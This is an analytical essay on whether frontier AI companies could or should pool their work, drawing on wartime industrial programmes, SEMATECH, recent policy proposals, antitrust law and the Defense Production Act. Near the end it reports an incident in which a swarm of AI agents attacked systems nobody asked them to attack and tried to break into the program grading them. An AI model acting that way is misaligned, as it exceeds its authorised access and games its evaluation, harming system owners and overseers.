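A fall of 1.4 points gives θ = 2.4 ÷ 28, or about 0.086. Each dollar spent at SEMATECH would therefore have saved each member about 9 cents, or $1.20 across all fourteen. The subsidy meant that members paid only 50 cents of each dollar, but they would have come out slightly ahead even if they had paid all of it. The calculation is rough, partly because the largest members paid less than 1 per cent.

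The estimate behind it is also shaky. For *SEMATECH Revisited*, Flamm and Wang obtained data from Irwin and Klenow but could not reproduce many of their results. One reported fall of 1.04 percentage points should have been 0.01. Twelve of the 71 companies in the data were not directly involved in making chips. Flamm and Wang added 46 companies and five more years of data, but the margins of error remained very large. They concluded, with reservations, that SEMATECH seemed to have reduced its members' research spending somewhat.

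They also showed that sharing can increase spending. Suppose two companies must each spend $60 million on preliminary research and $30 million on a project of their own to earn $80 million. Alone, each would lose $10 million, so neither starts. If they split the cost of one preliminary programme, each spends $60 million in total and makes a $20 million profit. Their combined research spending rises from nothing to $120 million, even though they avoid duplicating work. A change in spending therefore doesn't show whether cooperation was productive.

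After federal funding ended in 1996, SEMATECH's members paid more than they had before. Flamm and Wang considered this the only certain sign that a substantial share of members thought the consortium was worth the price. This is evidence about why firms joined and stayed. It is harder to establish whether the consortium made them better at manufacturing. Irwin and Klenow looked for an effect on the growth of output per worker, but the figures varied too much from year to year for them to tell whether there was one.

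## Who has proposed pooling AI companies, and how far do they cooperate now?

SEMATECH's members gave it money and lent it staff, but kept their most valuable processes to themselves. Some proposals for artificial intelligence (AI) go much further and would combine the work of the frontier AI companies in one national project. These companies, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable models of their time.

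The companies in such a merger would pool their researchers, data centres, know-how for training the next model, and model weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. Patents would matter little. As with other know-how, a company could not take back its weights or training methods once it had shared them.

### Plans for a single project

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the US government would take charge of building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. In *IV. The Project*, part of his series *Situational Awareness*, he expected the project to be under way at some point between late 2026 and 2028. He thought the leading companies would "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his), perhaps through a joint venture with the government and the big cloud-computing firms.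 A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power.

Aschenbrenner gave several reasons for the merger. He thought that a private company probably could not protect its model weights from Chinese intelligence, and that chief executives should not command what would amount to a weapon. He also thought competing companies might skip safety work to avoid losing their lead. He presented the merger mainly as a prediction, but he also considered it the best of several bad options.

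Aschenbrenner is right that the government was slow to take the atomic bomb seriously. It at first gave Enrico Fermi only about $6,000 for his research. But Aschenbrenner's plan for a few hundred scientists at one secret site sounds like Los Alamos, and most of the Manhattan Project's money went to plants run by separate companies, which had different jobs and learned little about one another's processes. The project is therefore a weak precedent for merging competitors. Aschenbrenner also compares his plan to the Defense Department's dealings with Boeing and Lockheed Martin. That is closer to how the army used DuPont and Union Carbide, but Boeing and Lockheed Martin are still separate companies. The rubber programme, in which competitors shared know-how about a common product, would have supported his argument better, but he does not discuss it.

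In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at all intellectual work. The specific measures were more modest: long-term government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the highest defence priority for their supplies. Neither would have required the companies to share anything with one another.

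Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, looked more closely at how a national project might work. The brothers, who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, spent a year on the study and interviewed more than 100 specialists. They proposed a partnership between the government and the companies, probably under the Department of Energy, which inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's weapons laboratories. Most of the specialists they asked, including some in government, doubted that officials could run such a project day to day. The brothers would therefore limit the government to supervising the project in general and closely monitoring its security, its control of the AI and its chain of command.

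Their main reason was security. They visited a $2 billion data centre with former special forces operators, one of whom thought an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component. The centre's head of security estimated that repairs would take at least six months. The brothers were also convinced that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every frontier AI company. Readers cannot check much of this, because many of the sources are anonymous and the published report has long redactions.

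The government paid for the wartime plants, but Harris and Harris would have private investors keep paying to make the project's AI more capable. Investors would receive profits from any models that were safe to sell. The government would pay for security, control and oversight, which investors have little reason to fund. The largest cloud companies expected to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to nearly a fifth of the federal discretionary budget, and Harris and Harris thought it would be hard for the government to replace that money.

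If companies merged, they could divide the revenue in proportion to their market values at the time. If three companies worth $900 billion, $600 billion and $300 billion joined, and the project later had $60 billion to distribute, they would receive $30 billion, $20 billion and $10 billion. But if the smallest company had secretly found a much better training method, it would have to share the method and would still receive only a sixth of the revenue, so it might prefer to delay joining until the discovery raised its share price. The same difficulty arises in Bittlingmayer's analysis of the aircraft pool.

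Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, asked how to make a centralised AI project less dangerous, without taking a position on whether the government should create one. She proposed a board of technical experts with legal power to stop the project from training a new model or giving an existing one more access. Staff could call an emergency pause, and a formal dissent procedure would have to resolve their objections as well as record them. Separate teams would pursue different approaches to safety because nobody knows which will work, just as the Manhattan Project paid for several ways of making bomb material.

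She modelled her warning system on CRITIC, a Cold War channel for urgent intelligence that the United States set up in 1959. Within a year, the time it took to get such intelligence to the White House fell from nine and a half hours to less than one. Compartmentalisation would make such a system less effective, since people who know only their own task may not recognise a danger elsewhere.

A merged project would also have to reconcile the companies' safety rules. In 2025 these rules tied new tests to growth in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of the training methods. OpenAI's rules called for new tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase.

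### The case against a merger

The government may be able to get what it wants without combining the companies. Under a forecast known as soft nationalisation, it would add controls gradually as its national security concerns grew. It could start by placing officials inside the companies or requiring them to report large training runs. Later it could restrict their customers, require its approval for training runs or demand seats on their boards. It would take full ownership only as a last resort.

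Supporters of this forecast point out how much the government would have to take over. Private investors had put more than $1 trillion into the industry by 2024, and some leading AI laboratories belong to much larger companies that have built their plans around the laboratories' work. Removing Google DeepMind from Google, for example, would disrupt Google's other products and provoke its shareholders. DuPont had no plutonium business in 1942, so the army had nothing comparable to take from it. A merger would also end the competition that many American officials credit for the country's lead.

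By December 2026, events had matched this forecast better than Aschenbrenner's. The companies were still separate, and the government was gaining influence over them without owning them. But the period in which he expected the merger had barely begun.

Another objection is that Aschenbrenner's reasoning would also have justified gathering the makers of electricity, steel and computers into a secret project, since these too became essential to armies. The government instead bought their products and kept only the last stages of weapons production secret. A country that has electricity and jet engines still cannot build an American stealth bomber without the blueprints and the engineers. On this view, nuclear weapons are unusual because the government controls so much of their production.

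The dispute is about whether an advanced AI model is more like a finished weapon or an ingredient. Some evidence from 2024 supports the second view. By Aschenbrenner's own figures, OpenAI's GPT-4 solved about 2 per cent of the problems in a software engineering test by itself, but between 14 and 23 per cent when used with Devin, a program that gave it tools and let it work in steps. If military uses depend on such additions, and on secret information that only the armed forces have, the government could protect those and leave the models to private companies. But if a model can do serious damage as soon as someone copies its weights, protecting only the additions and the secret information is not enough.

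Matt Chessen, a former diplomat, and Craig Martell, the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer, supported a large national programme in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). They wanted it to be open and civilian, like the Apollo programme. The government would build shared data collections, expand the electricity supply and pay for research that companies neglect. It would also help small businesses adopt AI, much as agricultural advisers once helped farmers. The companies would keep competing.

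They argued that a country gains more from using AI widely than from inventing it first, and that people will not use a technology they distrust. In their view, nuclear power never escaped its association with the bomb. They also thought that a secret race would suit China, which is good at building power stations and other huge projects quickly, and that knowledge of AI had already spread too widely to keep secret.

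They accurately describe the Manhattan Project as secret, military and devoted to one purpose, but their figure for its cost, about 0.4 per cent of national output a year, fits only the peak. The project spent $1.9 billion over roughly four years, when annual output averaged about $200 billion, so its average cost was a little over 0.2 per cent a year. Apollo also differed less from the Manhattan Project than they suggest, because it too had one overriding goal. The United States adopted that goal to beat the Soviet Union, so Apollo is better evidence that a national programme can be public than that it can avoid a race.

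Chessen and Martell disagree most strongly with the Harris brothers over secrecy. Harris and Harris thought the United States would have no real lead over China until it secured its laboratories, so faster progress would mainly help whoever was stealing the research. Chessen and Martell also wanted to protect expensive models from theft, but they expected wider secrecy to slow American progress more than China's.

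### What the companies share now

The companies' own cooperation is much narrower than any of these plans, and it has mostly concerned safety and security.

| | What the participants share | What they keep back |
|---|---|---|
| **Frontier Model Forum** | Warnings about flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | Weights and training methods |
| **Genesis Mission** | AI tools from companies; computers and scientific data from government laboratories | Each company's weights and methods, from its competitors |
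| **Outside evaluators at Anthropic** | Internal evidence, with the evaluators | Much of that evidence, from competitors and the public |
| **Measures of capability** | Graphs of how models have improved | How the companies improved them |
| **Cryptography findings** | The findings, with the government; a general warning, with the public | Methods and exact dates of discovery |

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum's members signed an agreement to exchange the kinds of warning listed in the table. A company can tell a competitor about a new way of tricking models into giving dangerous answers without revealing how it trained its own model.

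In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up scientific research with AI. Within a month the Department of Energy, which runs it, had announced agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Like the Manhattan Project's contractors, the companies work with the government and have little need to share knowledge with one another.

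The companies came closer to a common policy in September 2026. Within nine hours on Saturday 12 September, the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower development (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). An Anthropic researcher had recently resigned with a warning about the danger to humanity. Any of the companies could have slowed down alone, but their proposals depended on one another's cooperation and to some extent on regulation (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). Competition, the pursuit of profit and opposition from Trump were obstacles, and within a week the companies also faced an antitrust lawsuit.

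Anthropic took one step that did not need its competitors' agreement, giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised to do this, and he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the evaluators had started work and that a White House accord on superintelligence had encouraged similar steps at other companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* publishes figures on how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power.

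Competitors did not get the information that the evaluators saw. METR, a non-profit research group that tests AI models, investigated how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It published its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The report gives outsiders some assurance about safety, but they have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see. Anthropic considered even a description of its research pace valuable to competitors, which shows how far the companies are from pooling know-how.

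Amodei also wanted Congress to require risk assessments, independent audits and limits on the speed of development. Under his plan, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarises a report by Axios. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan regulatory capture, meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

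On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, suggested that companies agree on limits to how capable AI becomes. A company would have to put safeguards in place before passing each limit (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They did not propose a merger, and in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* they defended competition, saying it drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power.

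Companies that agree to a common limit need to measure it the same way. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a measure based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next piece of text a probability of 1 in 8 every time, its perplexity is 8. A better model that gives it a probability of 1 in 6 has a perplexity of 6. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is about 2.08 for the first model and 1.79 for the second. Pachocki published a graph of the losses of OpenAI's models going back to GPT-3.5.

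Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December with a similar graph for his company. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that AI companies rarely share such data and that he was eager to work on common measures. But he doubted that loss would make a good limit. Companies measure it after the first stage of training, before they use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing well. Loss therefore misses much of what makes a model capable, and a company at the limit could keep improving its model through reinforcement learning. Kaplan also thought the measure would be easy to game.

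The graphs let each company see how fast the other has progressed, but they show little about how to build a better model. They are also hard to compare, because loss depends on the test text and on how a company divides it into pieces. To enforce a common limit, the companies would have to agree on a shared test and let someone check the results, neither of which was needed to produce the graphs.

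The next day Anthropic and OpenAI announced, in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies had found them while testing unreleased models, reported them to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. They saw no immediate threat to the public, but supported the government's call for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that rely on different mathematics. They planned to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

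The companies restricted access to the findings and did not say whether they had shown each other their methods. *The New York Times* had reported that the National Security Agency asked them to pause their cryptography research. They did not announce a pause and argued that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Two companies working separately had both found weaknesses, which supports their argument.

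The episode weakens the comparison between AI and electricity, because the companies made discoveries that mattered to national security with their own general-purpose models, before the government had added any secret final stage. But it also weakens the argument that the government must merge the companies to deal with such discoveries, since both companies reported their findings while remaining competitors.

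## Do those conditions hold for AI companies?

Most of the conditions that helped firms cooperate in wartime are missing if the frontier AI companies are to merge their development work. The companies can manage without the government's orders or money, they sell close substitutes, and they have no established method to follow. Exchanging warnings about safety and security is easier, because a company gives up much less by sharing them.

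### A customer the companies can do without

In February 2026 President Trump directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's AI tools, according to Business Today's *Trump vs Anthropic* (2026). A similar order in 1917 could have closed an aircraft maker, but Anthropic had private customers and prospered. By September it had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to go public, as Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, an article critical of the company.

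The government had other suppliers too. *US DoD enters agreements with frontier AI companies amid Anthropic fight* (Whitford, 2026) reports that on 1 May the Defense Department, which was in litigation with Anthropic over contract language, announced agreements with seven frontier AI companies to connect their systems to its classified networks. The department could turn to them because competing AI companies sell much the same thing. A merger would leave it with one supplier and remove that bargaining power. In 1917, by contrast, nobody could offer the government a substitute for the Wright patent.

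### Money and computing power

The government persuaded companies to build rubber and plutonium plants by providing the capital, because they would not have risked their own money. AI companies already have investors who will take the risk. In September 2026 the companies whose leaders met Trump at the White House were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and other infrastructure, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

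The government could hardly buy the companies out. The Manhattan Project cost about $1.9 billion, roughly 1 per cent of a year's national output at the time. By 2024 Google, Microsoft and Meta, which all control frontier AI laboratories, were each worth more than $1 trillion, or over 3 per cent of a year's output.

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, worked out what spending on a wartime scale could buy. They wrote for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, and did not recommend such a project. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4 per cent of national output in its most expensive year, equivalent to about $122 billion in 2025. The Apollo programme's peak, 0.8 per cent, would be about $244 billion. Berg and Ho assumed three years of spending at the Apollo rate, with 80 per cent of it going on hardware. A dollar bought about 22 billion operations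 a second, and they expected this to improve by 30 per cent a year. Three years of purchases would therefore provide

0.8 × 244 billion × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 22 billion ≈ 1.7 × 10²² operations a second.

Suppose the chips train one model for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. If they run at 40 per cent of full speed, but use less precise arithmetic that doubles the speed, they would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations.

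Berg and Ho also made an estimate by projecting Nvidia's chip sales. If one project took over most of the AI chips in the United States, it would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, and could do about 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. Their final estimate was 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

The two methods give similar answers because private buyers were already on course to spend about $230 billion a year on hardware, nearly as much as the imagined government programme. Public money would therefore mostly replace private money. Berg and Ho estimate that a merger would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power by pooling the companies' chips. The computing power behind the largest models had been growing about fourfold a year, so this would bring progress forward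 by about a year. But the companies would lose sales, because many of those chips would otherwise be serving customers.

Electricity may be a bigger obstacle than Berg and Ho think. They estimated that the project would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average of 5.7, and thought that 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired generation already planned for 2027 could supply it. But an eight-chip H100 server drew 10,200 watts in 2025. At that rate, 27 million H100s would need about 38 gigawatts, including a tenth extra for cooling and other overheads. Berg and Ho reached their lower figure by assuming that newer chips would use less energy for the same work. They apparently also counted only 40 per cent of the chips' power because the chips would run at 40 per cent of full speed, but a slowed chip can still draw much of its normal power. With the newer chips counted at full power, the project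 would need about 18.5 gigawatts, more than twice the planned gas-fired capacity.

The government could help with sites, power and security. *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, written by an army general and a researcher and published by the Washington think tank CSIS, makes this case. It suggests that the army speed up contracting, lend Reserve and National Guard units for construction, and help companies protect data centres from foreign intelligence. The army did similar work at Oak Ridge and Hanford. None of this help would require AI companies to share anything with each other.

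### What a licence would transfer

The patents in the 1917 aircraft pool were already public, so the pool mostly gave its members permission to use them. AI companies' main assets are secret, and sharing some of those secrets would help a competitor far more than a patent licence would.

| Asset | What a competitor would gain | What it would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| **Model weights** | A finished model that it could run at once | The ability to train the next one |
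| **Training code and data** | The programs and the material | The reasons for each choice, and a record of what had failed |
| **Data centres** | Room for larger training runs | Better methods |
| **Researchers** | Know-how that nobody has written down | The colleagues and tools they left behind |

The government's right to use patents without the owner's consent would help little, because it does not cover trade secrets. A compulsory licence for weights would also be hard to limit. Wright-Martin could count the aircraft that used its patent and collect a royalty on each, but a company that hands over its weights has to trust the recipient not to copy them, study them or let anyone steal them.

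According to CSIS, AI development relies on "known math and model architectures", and companies compete by refining them and by getting more chips. If so, AI companies' secrets resemble the operating data that rubber companies exchanged during the war. An improvement at one GR-S plant was likely to work at the others because they all followed the same recipe. But AI companies train different models on different data, so an improvement at one may not work at another.

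Bittlingmayer's analysis of the aircraft pool helps explain why AI companies would hesitate even if it did work. In the example of three equal firms, free sharing left each one 0.5 better off, but this assumed that a firm lost nothing when its rivals became stronger. A firm that lost more than 0.5 this way would refuse to share. That loss was probably small for aircraft makers in 1917. AI companies could expect to lose more, because a subscriber can switch from ChatGPT to Claude, Gemini or Grok. The company with the best methods would lose the most, and Karpf thought in September that Anthropic was winning.

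Direct competitors did share know-how in the rubber and penicillin programmes. But the government took nearly all their wartime output, so they lost few sales when a competitor improved. SEMATECH's members sold to private customers, as AI companies mostly do, and kept their best processes to themselves.

Some of the firms involved in AI do have complementary skills. Nvidia designs chips, the AI companies train models on them, and power companies supply the electricity. A government could coordinate these firms as the army coordinated General Electric, Westinghouse and Allis-Chalmers at Y-12. But they already do business with one another, and coordinating them would not require OpenAI to share what it knows with Google.

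### No agreed product

The wartime programmes had measurable goals, such as 20,000 aircraft or a pound of plutonium a day. Artificial general intelligence has no agreed test, so the members of a national project could disagree about whether they had built it. Chessen and Martell add that AI, unlike a bomb with its single use, has countless uses, and a country could lead in some and lag in others.

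A government could set a target for computing power instead, but that would measure only what goes into a model. Wartime factories had a similar problem when they built Liberty engines much faster than the aircraft that would use them. Berg and Ho also warn that companies need time for trial runs before they train a much larger model. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer than expected and required much more staff effort. DuPont faced the same difficulty when it had to design Hanford before it had a working pilot plant.

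Some narrower tasks come closer to the wartime pattern, such as replacing the internet's vulnerable cryptography, because engineers can list the systems that need new methods and check when each has changed. Companies could work on this together without merging their research.

The government would also need people who could judge the companies' technical choices. It has gained some access. *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (Washington Examiner) describes agreements that let officials review models before release but do not block releases. The accord that Trump and the companies' leaders signed at the White House on 29 September leaves most of the checking to the companies. Each promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to evaluate the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives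 sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026) and suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". Ten people might be able to read the audit reports, but running a merged project would require a staff that could choose between rival training methods, as Groves did with rival barriers for K-25.

### Compulsion under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the President his main powers over industry. He can make a company accept a contract that national defence requires and control the distribution of scarce supplies. Hastings-Woodhouse describes how he might use these powers to force a merger without buying any company, by taking so much of the available computing power for a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model. She notes that a literal reading of the Act seems to allow this, but that lawyers dispute whether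 it would work without approval from Congress or the courts.

Some of these plans rely on powers the Act no longer gives the government. Berg and Ho expect the government to use it to requisition electricity from nearby power stations. But Congress let the Act's power to requisition property expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The government could still demand first place in the queue for turbines under the Act.

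Congress must regularly renew most of the remaining powers. They lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in late 2025. Congress then renewed them only until 30 September 2026. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, a Congressional Research Service paper, describes a bill to extend them for five more years.

The federal government has so far made only modest use of the Act on AI companies. In January 2024 President Biden's administration used it to make them report the results of safety tests (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). Trump's administration dropped the order behind this requirement a year later. During the Trump administration's dispute with Anthropic in 2026, commentators discussed the Act as a possible threat. Both cases concerned what a company owed the government, and neither involved giving its methods to a competitor.

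### Voluntary agreements and indemnity

The Act can also protect companies that cooperate. Section 708 lets competitors make voluntary agreements to help national defence. The President, or an official acting for him, must first find that conditions may directly threaten national defence or preparations for it. The companies and the government then negotiate the text. Before it can take effect, the Attorney General must find that the companies could not reasonably achieve the same purpose with an agreement less harmful to competition, or with no agreement at all. The Federal Register (2026) printed this test in a notice about nuclear fuel.

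A company that follows an approved agreement gains a limited defence if someone sues it under antitrust law. This part of the Act does not expire (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025), and the government has been using it. In April 2026 the Justice Department (2026) approved an updated agreement for a consortium of nuclear fuel companies, which it monitors with the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Energy.

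In June the Pentagon turned to munitions. Michael Cadenazzi, the official responsible for the defence industry, said the agreements would let suppliers "communicate and work together, essentially collude", according to Breaking Defense (2026). Competitors could discuss shortages of electronics, rocket motors and ammonium perchlorate, a chemical in rocket fuel. Defense One's *Defense Business Brief* (2026) compares the arrangement with an older agreement under which shipping companies make vessels available to the military in return for priority in carrying its peacetime cargo.

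AI companies could probably use section 708 to exchange information about foreign hackers, since that plainly helps national defence. They could also try to use it for a merged project to build military AI. An agreement to slow down would be harder to justify, because the law's main purpose is to secure supplies. Munitions makers, for example, are cooperating to produce more. The AI companies would have to persuade officials that uncontrolled AI development is itself a threat to national defence.

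Indemnity is simpler to arrange. Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, allows the President to let agencies make or change contracts without following the usual contracting laws when he thinks this would help national defence. The act applies only during a declared national emergency, but the United States has had at least one in force for decades. Agencies can use it to indemnify a contractor against unusually hazardous or nuclear risks. The contract has to define the risk, and the indemnity does not cover losses caused by a senior manager's bad faith or wilful misconduct. DuPont's contract for Hanford had almost the same exception.

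An agency could plausibly treat the escape of a dangerous AI system as an unusually hazardous risk. But the indemnity would cover only work under the contract, so it could protect a company that trained a model for the Defense Department but not one whose commercial chatbot had harmed a customer. DuPont's indemnity covered nearly all of its risk from plutonium because the company had no commercial plutonium business.

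### The waiver and the lawsuit

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed that AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. He foresaw trouble with antitrust law, warning that some of this would be "legally challenging", and wanted the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that his company did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation.

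On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They hope to represent subscribers across the country. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies agreed to improve their competing products more slowly, in breach of section 1 of the Sherman Act. They argue that slower progress makes a subscription worth less. They want three times their losses and a court order against the agreement.

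The plaintiffs rely on executives' statements and press reports because they have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". As Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, they treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent. The day after Altman announced that decision, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

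The plaintiffs do not deny that AI is dangerous. Their lead lawyer said that it "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-making companies controlled its safety. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down alone or ask Congress for rules. They also cite a July statement in which senior staff at several companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The statement hurts the companies if it shows the beginning of an agreement, but it also supports the companies' argument that none of them can safely act alone.

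The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement. Competitors who separately reach the same view do not break section 1, and praising a proposal does not commit a company to delaying a particular model. Lehane's remark is more useful to the plaintiffs than the public endorsements, though the companies may have been discussing safety tests rather than the pace of development.

Private citizens brought this case, so an assurance from the Justice Department would not end it. In 1941 Attorney General Jackson promised only that the government would not prosecute. An AI company would need an act of Congress or an approved agreement under section 708 to protect itself from lawsuits by its own subscribers.

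The government was in any case less friendly than in 1941. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that the administration saw the companies' request for an exemption as an attempt to keep out competitors. Some senators were more receptive. Earlier in 2026 they had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but Congress had not enacted one when the subscribers sued.

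Outside experts also do not agree that the companies need a waiver. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse and proposes structured safety talks. Miller, a lawyer at a large firm, writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

An article in Lawfare, a legal publication, suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issue guidance on joint safety research. The agencies could state that they will judge such research under the rule of reason, which weighs its benefits against any harm to competition. The companies fear that a court will instead treat their cooperation like price-fixing and condemn it without weighing the benefits. Guidance would not bind private plaintiffs, but it might persuade a judge.

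### Warnings, pace and development

Much of the argument over a waiver runs together three kinds of cooperation that ask very different things of a company.

| | Exchanging warnings | Agreeing on a pace | Merging development |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What a company gives up** | Usually little | Sales and progress it might have made | Its technical lead |
| **Antitrust risk** | Low if it keeps to safety and security | High | High |
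| **Closest precedent** | SEMATECH's exchange of "precompetitive" information | None in the wartime programmes | The rubber programme |

A warning about a new way of stealing model weights can help a competitor a great deal and do almost no harm to the company that sends it. Bittlingmayer's reasoning implies that firms will share such warnings freely, and the members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to do so. Sharing other information can harm a company more. Reporting a flaw in its own model may embarrass it, and Anthropic withheld much of the evidence in METR's assessment because it could have helped competitors develop AI faster. A government could reduce this harm by collecting the reports itself and passing on only what other companies need to protect themselves.

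Agreeing on a pace is harder. Firms in the aircraft, rubber and penicillin programmes shared methods in order to produce more, so a firm that secretly made extra progress was doing what the government wanted, whereas in a slowdown it would be cheating. One leading AI company has said it expects to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier do so "in a verifiable manner", according to another Lawfare article. That promise is worth little until someone can verify what the other developers are doing. The outside evaluators Amodei proposed might be able to, if every company admitted them.

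Amodei argues that coordination would let companies do vital safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This is a good reason for the companies to support a slowdown, but it is also why antitrust lawyers distrust one. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to a faster competitor, but if all the companies slow down, their customers have nowhere better to go. The benefit to the public depends on what the companies do with the time, which is easier to check if they commit in advance to particular safety work.

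### Who would hold the results?

The aircraft makers kept their patents, the rubber companies bought most of the wartime plants they had run, and the government kept the bomb plants. None of these ownership arrangements is a good model for a merged AI project.

If each company kept a copy of the final weights, as the aircraft makers kept access to the pool, the companies would resume competing with the same product. The leader would foresee this and have good reason to stay out. If the government sold the project to one company, as it sold the butyl plants to Standard Oil and its affiliates, the buyer could have a monopoly on the most capable AI in the world. The government could avoid both problems by keeping the weights itself. But Chessen and Martell warn that a secret, centralised project would concentrate power among a few people, and government ownership would not remove that danger.

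The project's members would also have to agree on when it was over. The wars ended with surrenders, but a race with China might have no clear end. Rubber companies became reluctant to share once they expected to own the plants. AI researchers could similarly hold back their best ideas, hoping to use them later at a private company.

Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants leaders to plan the end of the project before they begin it. They would have to decide how to use a decisive advantage without violence, while leaving rival countries their sovereignty and giving them no reason to attack. She concedes that this may be impossible and says that, if so, the project should give priority to diplomacy.

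### What a crisis would change

A crisis could quickly restore many of the missing conditions. Pearl Harbor did so for synthetic rubber, after Standard's earlier plans for sharing it had failed. A war over Taiwan could have a similar effect on AI, because it would cut the supply of advanced chips. Companies that could no longer buy enough chips would have a reason to pool those they had. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power. The government would be willing to pay almost any price, and judges and officials would worry less about subscribers' losses.

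An accident could also create these conditions. Amodei described a recent incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to break into the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but he feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. After such a disaster, companies might welcome an indemnity and a government that told them what to do. Their commercial lead would also be worth less if the public no longer trusted their products.

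This argument explains well why firms might sign, but is less convincing about what they would then produce. An emergency can bring a dominant buyer, public money and antitrust protection within weeks, but not a common recipe or a government staff that understands the technology. The aircraft programme had an emergency, an enormous budget and a patent pool, and still delivered few combat aircraft. The rubber companies had a common recipe within months of Pearl Harbor because German factories had been making the product for years. Even so, their plants fell far short of the 1943 target.

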